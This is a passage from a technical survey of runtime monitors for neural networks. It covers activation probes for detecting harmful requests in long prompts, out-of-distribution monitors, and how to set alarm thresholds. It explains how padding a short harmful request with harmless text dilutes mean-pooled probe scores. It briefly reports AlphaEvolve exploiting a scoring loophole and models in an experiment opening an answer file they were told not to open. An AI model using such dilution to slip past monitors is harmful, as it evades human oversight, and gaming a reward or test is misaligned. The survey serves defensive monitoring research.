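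The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in each window of tokens and keeps the highest average, which makes it a compromise between averaging all the scores and taking their maximum. Kramár and colleagues attribute it to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), whose probes were meant to spot conversations that might lead to serious harm. The Gemini team combined it with attention by taking an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and keeping the highest. Their version uses ten attention heads by default.

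All of these rules can run on a stream. Attention may seem to need a fresh pass over the whole text for each new token, but Kramár and colleagues show that it does not. For each head, the monitor keeps the current weighted average A and the sum Z of the exponentials so far. When a new token arrives with attention score s and value v, the monitor adds exp(s) to Z and then computes

β = exp(s) / Z

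new A = A + β × (v - A)

This is a moving average whose rate changes with every token. The monitor can discard the activation afterwards.

### Short attacks in long texts

Imagine a prompt of 10,000 tokens in which 20 consecutive tokens ask for something harmful and score +4 each, while the other 9,980 score -2. The mean is

(20 × 4 - 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = -1.99

A text with no harmful request would score -2, so no usable threshold separates the two, which is known as the dilution problem. A rolling mean over 10 tokens reaches +4 inside the harmful passage, and the maximum of that mean stays at +4 however much harmless text follows. This depends on the harmful tokens being close together. If the 20 tokens were far apart, the best window would hold one of them and nine harmless ones, for a mean of -1.4. The maximum over single tokens would still be +4.

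An attention probe can resist dilution only if it gives harmful tokens enough weight. If each harmful token gets k times the weight of a harmless one, the weighted average in the example is above zero only when k exceeds about 250. For the same 20 harmful tokens, a k of 25 would be enough in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens would require about 22,500. Training a probe only on short prompts does not push it to learn such extreme ratios.

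Text monitors have a similar weakness. *LongGuard* (2026) studies language models that classify texts as safe or unsafe. It measures the share of attention that goes from the token stating the classification to an unsafe passage. This share fell as more harmless text surrounded the passage. With the passage repeated so that it was no longer rare, the share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250. The proportion of harmless text therefore probably caused the drop, rather than the length of the text.

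Scoring in windows doesn't help with every property. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tests a detector that compares a prompt with a bank of stored examples. For prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, splitting the prompt into windows and averaging the two highest scores clearly improved the detection of unsafe content. When the task was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage, the same change made almost no difference or made the results worse.

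### False alarms in long texts

Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because every additional window is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a harmless window crosses the threshold once in a million times. Over a million independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 - (1 - 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

So a prompt of about a million tokens, which Gemini accepts, would set off the alarm more often than not, even though the error rate per window looks tiny.

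Neighbouring 10-token rolling windows share nine tokens, so they are not independent and tend to raise false alarms together. The figure of 63 per cent is therefore too high, but the problem remains. A million tokens contain 100,000 non-overlapping windows, and if these are independent, they alone give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

One remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of windows grows. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) runs several statistical alarms at once to detect a deteriorating model. It uses the union bound, under which the chance that any alarm goes off is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. To keep the chance of any false alarm over a million windows below 1 per cent, a developer would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million per window. Checking such a rate takes a very large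 amount of harmless text. The paper also simulated twelve independent signals, with thresholds that produced no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, individual signals raised false alarms 4 to 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of the twelve did so 98.5 per cent of the time.

It is simpler to calibrate the threshold on the score the monitor acts on. If the monitor takes a maximum over a whole prompt, the developer can compute that maximum for many harmless prompts and use those values to set the threshold. This works only if the calibration prompts are about as long as the real ones. For a stream with no fixed end, *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes limiting false alarms up to a chosen point from limiting them over the entire stream. It warns that taking an unadjusted maximum over many starting points can break a guarantee that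 covers the entire stream.

A probe misses more when its threshold is stricter. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that monitors an AI agent for calls that leak information. With a threshold for single calls, the probe detected 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5 per cent of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. With a strict threshold for whole episodes, it detected 10 of 38 leaking episodes.

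### The Gemini comparison

Kramár and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of these rules on very long prompts, using probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts and set the thresholds on validation prompts chosen to differ from the test prompts. For example, the ordinary traffic in the validation set included no coding requests, while in the test set it was all coding requests.

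The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made the harmless ones by putting the contents of related public code repositories before or after real coding requests. The attacks were similar, but with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Other test sets contained innocent security questions (such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked), conversations that turned malicious over several turns, attacks altered with known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

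To rank the classifiers by a single number, the researchers used a weighted error. Its published values follow from

error = (50 × F + 2 × N + 5 × M) / 57

where F is the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, N is the average false positive rate on innocent security discussions, and M is the average share of attacks missed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working as a text monitor, had an F of 0.5 per cent, an N of 16.9 per cent and an M of 11.5 per cent, which gives 2.04 per cent. F has by far the largest weight because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

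The table gives the long-prompt results for most of the classifiers, in per cent. "Rolling attention" is the maximum of attention-weighted rolling means. Some probes were trained with one rule and scored with another.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
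| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.50 |
| Design from automated search | 4.76 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Linear, mean | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
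| Attention, scored with MultiMax | 0.0 | 43.97 | 21.93 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 | 38.14 |

The mean linear probe missed 13.69 per cent of short attacks but 99.13 per cent of long ones, and the attention probe missed 9.98 per cent and 87.88 per cent. After a switch to MultiMax scoring, the trained attention probe caught every long attack, but it flagged 43.97 per cent of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.88 per cent of short ones. The linear probe with a moving average also raised many false alarms, because its α of 0.5 made it close to a plain maximum. Rolling attention avoided both the very high miss rates and the very high false alarm rates.

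The mean linear probe may look somewhat worse than it should. In a side experiment on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues got a median AUROC of about 0.81 with their linear probe, while earlier researchers had reached about 0.95 with logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. Kramár's team attributes the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Dilution predicts the jump between short and long prompts, and poor settings would not explain it.

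In the paper's results table, the probe that uses rolling attention with MultiMax scoring has an error of 2.50 per cent, which is higher than that of Flash and Pro, although the text claims that it outperforms all the language-model classifiers. Several probes came close to those two larger models at a tiny fraction of their cost, and clearly beat Flash Lite.

The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. Because each group of tests enters as an average, one extra percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts counts as much as 25 extra points of missed long attacks. An attention probe that misses 88 per cent of long attacks can therefore rank above a MultiMax probe that misses 0.4 per cent but flags 7.76 per cent of long harmless prompts. When the researchers lowered the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, rolling attention came first, with 0.87 per cent for a 20-head version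 and 0.88 for the selected probe, against 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. But with the thresholds this weighting produced, the selected probe missed 70 per cent of the attacks rewritten as stories.

Small differences in the table mean little. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed seven, or 3.03 per cent. When the researchers resampled their seeds, the selected probe, which uses rolling scores, beat the automatically designed one 51 per cent of the time and the MultiMax-scored version of the same probe 48 per cent of the time. They chose the rolling-score version because its results had much narrower error bars than the MultiMax version's.

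The selected probe solved the length problem but still missed 26 per cent of the attacks that built up over several turns and 42 per cent of the attacks rewritten as stories. The moving-average probe missed only 5 and 14 per cent respectively, but it flagged 75 per cent of the innocent multi-turn conversations about security.

### Training on long prompts

The direct way to counter dilution is to include long prompts in training. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34 per cent of long attacks, so the design can handle long prompts. But the memory problems described earlier made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe came within 0.3 percentage points of the attention probe's weighted error without any long prompts in training.

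The extra computation may be worthwhile for a developer who trains a single probe and rarely changes it. The Gemini team wanted to try thousands of designs with many seeds each, so a 22-fold increase is hard to accept. If the texts a probe will monitor are about as long as those it was trained on, developers have little reason to avoid plain attention. On the public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, attention probes did about as well as any other method, with a median AUROC of about 0.98.

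### Automated search for designs

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better rules with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score well. The search began with an attention probe and produced about 2,500 designs. One early success was in effect MultiMax with learned weights for the heads, although the prompt had included only attention. The final design computes a set of features for each token, takes the highest and lowest value of each feature across the text, and uses a weighted sum of these values as the score.

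The paper reports that the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one, under the error measure the search used. On the main measure, the error fell by a little over a quarter, from 3.53 to 2.53 per cent. The researchers suspect that some of the early progress was luck, since a random seed that happens to suit the validation data can make a design score well. The search also had an advantage over the hand-made probes because its feedback included results on long prompts, though the probes did not train on them.

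Like other optimizers, AlphaEvolve exploits loopholes in the score. In a separate search for better jailbreaks, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. Late in the probe search, the code filled with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers attributed this to one of their instructions that asked for a crazy idea. They advise starting with small runs and tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing.

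### Asking for more evidence

Rules based on a maximum have another weakness, which has to do with vocabulary. He and colleagues argue that both the softmax-weighted loss and hard maximums lead probes to rely on a few high-scoring tokens. In biology and chemistry, those are often technical terms that appear just as much in a legitimate discussion. Their alternative keeps the 16-token windows but trains on the average of the eight highest window scores:

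z = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest z̄ₜ)

For harmless conversations only, they add a penalty on uneven scores:

penalty = Σₜ pₜ × (z̄ₜ - μ)² / Σₜ pₜ

Here pₜ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the window's score, and μ is the average score under the same weights. The penalty is large when a few windows stand out from the other suspicious ones. The probes were generally worse when the penalty applied to both harmful and harmless conversations than when it applied only to harmless ones, probably because real attacks can be spread over separate passages.

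On the chemistry tests, the log-space AUROC, which emphasizes low false positive rates, was as follows, in per cent:

| Training rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Sliding window with softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Eight highest windows with penalty | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

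The improvement over the softmax-weighted loss is consistent but modest, and on Llama it is about the same size as the standard deviation of the new method's results. Rolling attention, the Gemini team's choice, came last of the four. But the conversations averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so they hardly tested the problem rolling attention was designed for.

It is also unclear whether the new rule works for the reason He and colleagues give. Their windows overlap, so one extremely high token score raises all sixteen windows that contain it, enough to fill the top eight. The rule therefore favors evidence from several places but doesn't require it. The probes still raised false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many consecutive windows score high and there is no isolated spike to penalize.

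## Monitors that learn what normal activations look like

A supervised probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might go wrong for a car's camera network. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a tool for comparing monitors, gives the hypothetical example of a traffic-sign network that is trained on pictures from Nevada and is then shown a European sign, rain, or a billboard with an elephant on it. For perception networks, developers therefore often record the network's activations on trusted data, usually the training set, and have the monitor flag any input whose activations fall outside that record. Researchers call such an input "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the training data.

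The alternative that needs the least computation is to use the network's confidence and flag any image whose highest class probability from the final softmax is below a threshold. But a classifier can only assign images to the classes it was trained on, and ordinary training does not train it to be less confident about other images, such as the pictures of clothing shown to the digit network earlier.

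### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each activation to a string of ones and zeros. Their monitor reads a ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features. A neuron with a positive value counts as 1 and a neuron at zero counts as 0. The developer builds the record after training:

1. Run all the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
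2. Add each image's pattern to the set for its class.
3. Choose a tolerance, the number of neurons that may differ from a stored pattern.

At run time, the network classifies an image, and the monitor compares the image's activation pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It measures the Hamming distance between patterns, which is the number of positions in which they differ. If the smallest distance is greater than the tolerance, the monitor raises a warning.

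Suppose the layer has four neurons and the class has two stored patterns, 1011 and 1001. A new image produces 0110. This pattern differs from 1011 in three positions and from 1001 in all four, so the smallest distance is 3. With a tolerance of 1, the monitor flags the image.

The tolerance strongly affects how many patterns the monitor accepts. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns. In this example, the monitor accepts 2 of them at a tolerance of 0, 8 at a tolerance of 1 and 14 at a tolerance of 2. At a tolerance of 3 it accepts all 16, so it can never raise an alarm. Cheng and colleagues raise the tolerance step by step on a validation set until a flagged image is reasonably likely to be misclassified.

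The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact flow chart that checks one neuron at each step. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. The researchers tested the monitor on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on German traffic signs. The digit monitor read all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer. The traffic-sign monitor covered only the stop sign and read a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer.

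| Network | Tolerance | Images flagged (%) | Share of flagged images that were misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6 | 31.66 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92 | 10.13 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0 | 19.44 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08 | 41.17 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58 | 54.54 |

A higher tolerance makes each alarm more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor catches fewer errors. The digit percentages are consistent with 10,000 images, of which the network misclassified 119. At a tolerance of 0, the monitor flagged 82 of those errors and raised 684 false alarms. At a tolerance of 2, it flagged 19 errors and raised 41 false alarms. The same calculation isn't possible for the stop sign, because the published error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign.

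These images came from the same collections as the training data, so the figures show how well the monitor detects ordinary mistakes. They give little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar inputs, such as elephants on billboards. The paper also does not compare the monitor with output confidence.

### Boxes

An on/off pattern ignores how active a neuron is. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the range of each neuron's values instead. For every class, they collect the activations of the correctly classified training images and store each neuron's minimum and maximum. These ranges form a box with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. At run time, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the activation lies inside a box for the predicted class. Otherwise, it raises a warning.

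In their small example, five training images of one class give a two-neuron layer the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new activation of (0.03, 0.35) would fall inside the box, and (0.10, 0.35) outside it.

If a class's activations form two separate groups, a single box around both also covers the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. They can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. In one digit experiment with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent was enough to eliminate false alarms.

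To imitate unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained each network on only some of a dataset's classes and tested it on all of them. They used digits, clothing, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted detection rates in bar charts for each number of known classes, without giving an overall rate. They report that output confidence did poorly as a monitor when the network had been trained on few classes, even with thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.99, because the softmax gave unfamiliar images probabilities close to 0 or 1 too. A confidence threshold is a special case of their method, in which the box around the output layer runs from the threshold to 1 for the predicted class. Combining the confidence threshold with the box monitor did not clearly improve on the boxes alone.

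Checking activations against boxes is fast. On the digits, checking 10,000 images at four layers took about 2 seconds on a laptop, against 17 seconds for on/off patterns at one layer. Preparing the boxes took longer than preparing the pattern record, which took 48 seconds. Building the boxes took 8 seconds, but the clustering, which the paper's timing table lists separately, took another 159. Memory was a more serious problem for the pattern monitor, which ran out of its 8 gigabytes on a layer of 84 neurons.

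More elaborate shapes were not worth the extra computing time in these tests. "Octagons", which also limit how pairs of neurons vary together, took 121 seconds at one layer. They detected less and raised more false alarms than boxes at four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), by Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, also settled on boxes after a preliminary look at other shapes.

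### Statistical distance

Boxes treat each neuron separately, so they ignore correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons usually rise and fall together. An activation with one high and the other low would be strange, even if both values were within their usual ranges. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for these correlations by measuring how far an activation is from the average relative to how the data normally vary.

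Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that each class's activations form a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). From the training images, they compute the average activation μ for each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. With f(x) as the activation for a new image x, the score is

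M(x) = max over c of -(f(x) - μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) - μ_c)

An image's score is minus its squared distance to the nearest class, so a low score means the image is unusual. The monitor flags any image that scores below a threshold.

For a small example, suppose there is one class with average (0, 0), and two neurons that each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The squared distance of an activation (a, b) is then

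(a² - 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

For (1, 1) this gives 1.1, and for (1, -1) it gives 10. The two activations are at the same Euclidean distance from the average, and a box that allows each neuron values from -2 to 2 would accept both.

Lee and colleagues refine the score in two ways. They change every pixel of the image very slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate normal from unfamiliar images more clearly. They also take a weighted sum of scores from several layers. The plain score uses only the activations from the network's ordinary pass, but the pixel change requires extra passes for every layer in the sum.

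One test used a 34-layer ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The researchers set each threshold so that 5 per cent of normal images raised a false alarm.

| Method | House numbers detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 32.5 |
| ODIN, an improved form of output confidence | 86.6 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.5 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5 |
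| Mahalanobis with pixel change | 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4 |

The full method also outperformed output confidence and ODIN on every other combination of network and dataset in the study. But Lee and colleagues tuned the pixel change and the layer weights on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 unfamiliar images of the same kind they were testing for. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs the network will receive can't do this.

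They therefore repeated the tests, tuning the method on adversarial images, which are normal images altered slightly to fool the network. For a ResNet trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the share of house-number images detected fell from 91.9 to 41.9 per cent, and the share of images detected from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, fell from 90.9 to 56.6 per cent. The method still did better than output confidence, which detected about 20 per cent of each, but by a much smaller margin.

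### Later comparisons with output confidence

That advantage did not hold in a larger benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tests about 40 methods under the same rules, and the images it uses for tuning share no categories with the unfamiliar test images. It divides unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which resemble the known images, and "far" ones, such as digits or textures for a network trained on objects. The table gives the AUROC for three methods. The ImageNet network was trained on 1,000 classes of photograph.

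| Known images | Unfamiliar images | Output confidence | Plain Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | near | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet | far | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance did worse than output confidence in every row. Combining several layers, which had helped a lot in the original study, gave even lower scores, and on near images for ImageNet it was no better than guessing. The stricter tuning rules may explain why combining layers did so badly, but not why the plain score, which has nothing to tune, lost its lead on CIFAR-10. The benchmark used a smaller version of ResNet, which may be part of the reason.

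The relative version corrects the distance using a second bell curve fitted to all the classes together, so features that make an image look unusual for every class count for less. On these tests, the corrected method matches output confidence or beats it by a few points, which is a small gain for a method that needs access to the network's internals.

The results also depend on what has changed in the image. Azeem and colleagues trained a small network on digits and compared 19 monitors. These are some of their AUROC values:

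| Unfamiliar images | Output confidence | Plain Mahalanobis | GradNorm | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with added noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotated digits | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

GradNorm, which scores an image by the gradients it produces in the network, was the best monitor for noise and among the worst for inverted colours. Plain Mahalanobis distance beat output confidence in all five rows, unlike in OpenOOD. The nearest-neighbour monitor measures how far an activation is from the closest recorded ones. Its AUROC of 0 means it separated the images perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Its values are below 0.5 throughout, so the score may have the wrong sign in this software,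 in which case the table exaggerates how much the methods differ. Azeem and colleagues left out box monitors because they have no single threshold to vary, although the enlargement factor could probably serve as one.

The rankings change again on medical images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 methods on tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans, and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over. They also want a monitor to flag changes in image style or quality, such as those caused by a new scanner or by smoke in a surgical video, because a medical network trained on limited data may fail on them. Some OpenOOD tests count such images as normal because the right answer is still one of the known classes.

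No method has since proved clearly best. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still compares its new method with output confidence, Mahalanobis variants and nearest neighbours.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Patterns and boxes come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, and they offer guarantees that the Mahalanobis distance does not. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it. Cheng and colleagues claim that when their monitor reports an unseen pattern, that pattern is absent from the record, even counting the patterns added by the tolerance. They argue that this certainty makes such a monitor easier to certify for use in a car.

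The guarantee covers agreement with the record, not the correctness of the answer. The digit monitor met it perfectly at a tolerance of 2, yet it raised no alarm for 100 of the 119 errors, and 41 of its 60 alarms were for correct answers. A network may also give the right answer for an unfamiliar image. Azeem and colleagues point out that a network trained on CIFAR-10 can correctly recognise a truck in a picture from a traffic-sign dataset.

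Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. If a monitor with converged boxes rejects an answer, the image does not belong to the predicted class, but an answer it accepts may still be wrong. A finite set of images can't show that the boxes have converged, so the researchers imitated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the record. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because the monitor never rejects an image it was built from.

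*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extends the record to include every pattern or value that could result if a training image's activation at an earlier layer changed by no more than a chosen amount. The monitor is then certain to accept any input that stays that close to a training image at that layer, which should reduce false alarms. The paper also uses several bits per neuron to record which interval the neuron's value lies in. On/off patterns and minimum-maximum ranges are special cases of this encoding.

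Boxes can also support a proof about the network's output. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes how. Proving that no possible image leads to a dangerous output is usually too hard, because an image has so many pixels. The developer instead proves that no activation inside the box leads to a dangerous output, which involves only the layers after the reading point. At run time, the monitor checks that each activation is in fact inside the box. In the toy network from the beginning, the output is 0.5 times the first middle-layer neuron plus 4 times the second. If the box runs from 0 to 2 for the first and from 0 to 1 for the second, the output cannot exceed

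0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5

for any input the monitor accepts. If the output were a steering angle, this would rule out anything sharper than 5 degrees. It would not show that 4 degrees was right for the road ahead.

A statistical monitor depends more on its assumptions. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, 99.7 per cent of them lie within three standard deviations of the average. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality as a more cautious rule because it holds for any distribution. But it guarantees only that at least 89 per cent of values lie in that range, so a monitor based on it would need a much wider range to guarantee as few false alarms.

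### Larger networks

Binary decision diagrams work for up to about 200 neurons, but a layer of a modern network can have thousands. Cheng and colleagues therefore monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's score. At the last hidden layer, these are usually the ones with the largest weights to that class. A later method by Olber and co-workers, which the tutorial describes, stores the patterns in a plain table on a GPU instead of a diagram and compares each new pattern with all of them in parallel. A table of 60,000 patterns of 512 bits takes up less than 4 megabytes.

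Convolutional layers, common in image networks, produce a grid of values for each feature, with one value for each position in the image. Recording every value would make the patterns very long, and moving an object slightly would change them. Olber's group and Lee's group both reduce each grid to a single number before recording the pattern.

Boxes need only two numbers per neuron, so storage is rarely a problem. But false alarms add up over neurons, as they do over the windows of a long text. If each neuron in a layer of 1,000 left its recorded range on one normal image in 10,000, independently of the others, the monitor would flag almost 10 per cent of normal images. Hashemi and co-workers, whose method the tutorial also describes, raise an alarm only when the number of neurons outside their ranges exceeds a limit. With a limit of two, the false alarm rate in this example would fall to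 about 0.015 per cent. Real neurons are not independent, so the gain would probably be smaller, and the monitor would miss inputs that push only one or two neurons out of range.

There is still fairly little evidence from large networks. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues lists 16 monitoring methods published between 2019 and 2024, six of which were tested on the MNIST digits.

### Object detection

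The methods so far assume that the network gives one answer per image. An object detector in a car has to find every pedestrian, vehicle and cyclist in a scene, and it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, label it wrongly or get its size wrong. Cheng and colleagues expected their patterns to extend directly to detectors that divide the image into a grid, because each cell makes its own predictions. In practice, the extension has required separate research. LIVE Lab, a research group at Masaryk University, calls object detection a more challenging task on its page *Runtime Monitoring of Neural Network* and wants to extend its work on activations to it.

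One solution is to check each detected object separately. In 2024, Wu and co-workers published Box Abstraction Monitors, which place several boxes around the activations in the last layers of the detector Faster R-CNN. Those layers examine one candidate region at a time. Schotschneider and colleagues report that the monitor performed strongly on two driving datasets and added very little computation. Hashemi's group has monitored neuron values in another detector, PolyYOLO, on street scenes.

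Checking detected objects can't reveal a pedestrian the detector has missed, because there is no predicted class to compare with a record. To catch missed objects in detectors that use laser-scanner data, Yatbaz and co-workers' monitor reads activations for the whole scene at early, middle and late layers of the network's main feature extractor. According to the survey, the earlier layers helped detect errors better than the final one. Pattern and box monitors usually read layers close to the output because they assume that inputs of the same class produce the most similar activations there, but those activations may contain little information about a missed pedestrian.

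## Turning a probe's score into a decision in deployed systems

Someone has to decide what the service does with a score, whether it comes from a trained probe or from a distance to normal activations. The best choice depends on how accurate the monitor is, how common harm is, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### When harm is rare

Goodfire, a company that builds tools for reading networks' internal values, reportedly launched a monitor in October 2026 on Baseten, a service that hosts AI models. According to a news aggregator, the monitor catches 94 per cent of bad sessions and flags 8.7 per cent of safe ones. These figures are second-hand and need some caution. They also don't include the base rate, the share of all sessions that are bad, which is needed to work out how likely a flagged session is to be bad.

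Assume that 1 session in 1,000 is bad. A million sessions then include 1,000 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 940. It also flags 8.7 per cent of the 999,000 safe sessions, which makes 86,913 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

940 / (940 + 86,913) = 1.07 per cent

In general, if π is the base rate, R the share of bad sessions caught and F the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 - π)F)

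The same monitor gives very different results at other base rates:

| Assumed share of bad sessions | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.8 |
| 1 in 10 | 54.6 |
| 9 in 10 | 99.0 |

The last row would be absurd for a public chatbot, but not for every use of a probe. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. When cheating is that common, a probe for it can have a fairly high false positive rate and its flags will still nearly always be right.

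If 1 session in 1,000 is bad and the probe catches 94 per cent of bad sessions, its false positive rate would have to fall from 8.7 to 0.094 per cent for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold enough to achieve this would also reduce the share of bad sessions the probe catches.

A service can also wait for more evidence about the same user. An alarm multiplies the odds that a session is bad by R/F, which is about 10.8 for these figures. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious in every session and errors in different sessions are independent. After one alarm, the chance that the user is malicious is about 1 per cent. It rises to 10 per cent after alarms in two out of two sessions, and to 56 per cent after three out of three. But real errors are not independent. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions set off the monitor once will probably set it off again, so repeated alarms are weaker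 evidence than this calculation suggests.

### Choosing a threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to limit the rate of false alarms. The developer runs the monitor on a large collection of harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share score above it. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This method needs no harmful examples, but it needs many harmless ones. At a limit of 0.1 per cent, a threshold set from 1,000 conversations depends on a single score. Even with 100,000 conversations, where the threshold depends on the hundredth-highest score, chance would typically move the true rate about a tenth of its intended value in either direction.

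The conversations used to set the threshold must also be harmless. If a developer uses unlabelled traffic in which 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack, a perfect probe will put exactly those attacks in the top 0.1 per cent. A threshold set from the budget will then be above nearly everything the monitor is meant to catch. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring conversations before setting the threshold.

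A system set to refuse a given share of one dataset may refuse a different share of other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tested one system with separate classifiers for prompts and answers and another with a single classifier for both. They set both to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, but on production traffic the first refused 0.073 per cent and the second 0.038 per cent.

The other common approach is to put a price on each kind of error. As described earlier, Kramár and colleagues give false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation prompts. Because the weights apply to rates, what they imply about the price of a single error depends on the base rate. The expected cost per prompt is

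π × (cost of a miss) × M + (1 - π) × (cost of a false alarm) × F

where M is the share of attacks missed. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a ten-to-one weighting of F over M means that one missed attack costs as much as about 100 false alarms. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attack, it costs as much as about 10,000. A developer who sets the weights without estimating the base rate is therefore choosing a price without knowing what it is.

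### Cascades with two thresholds

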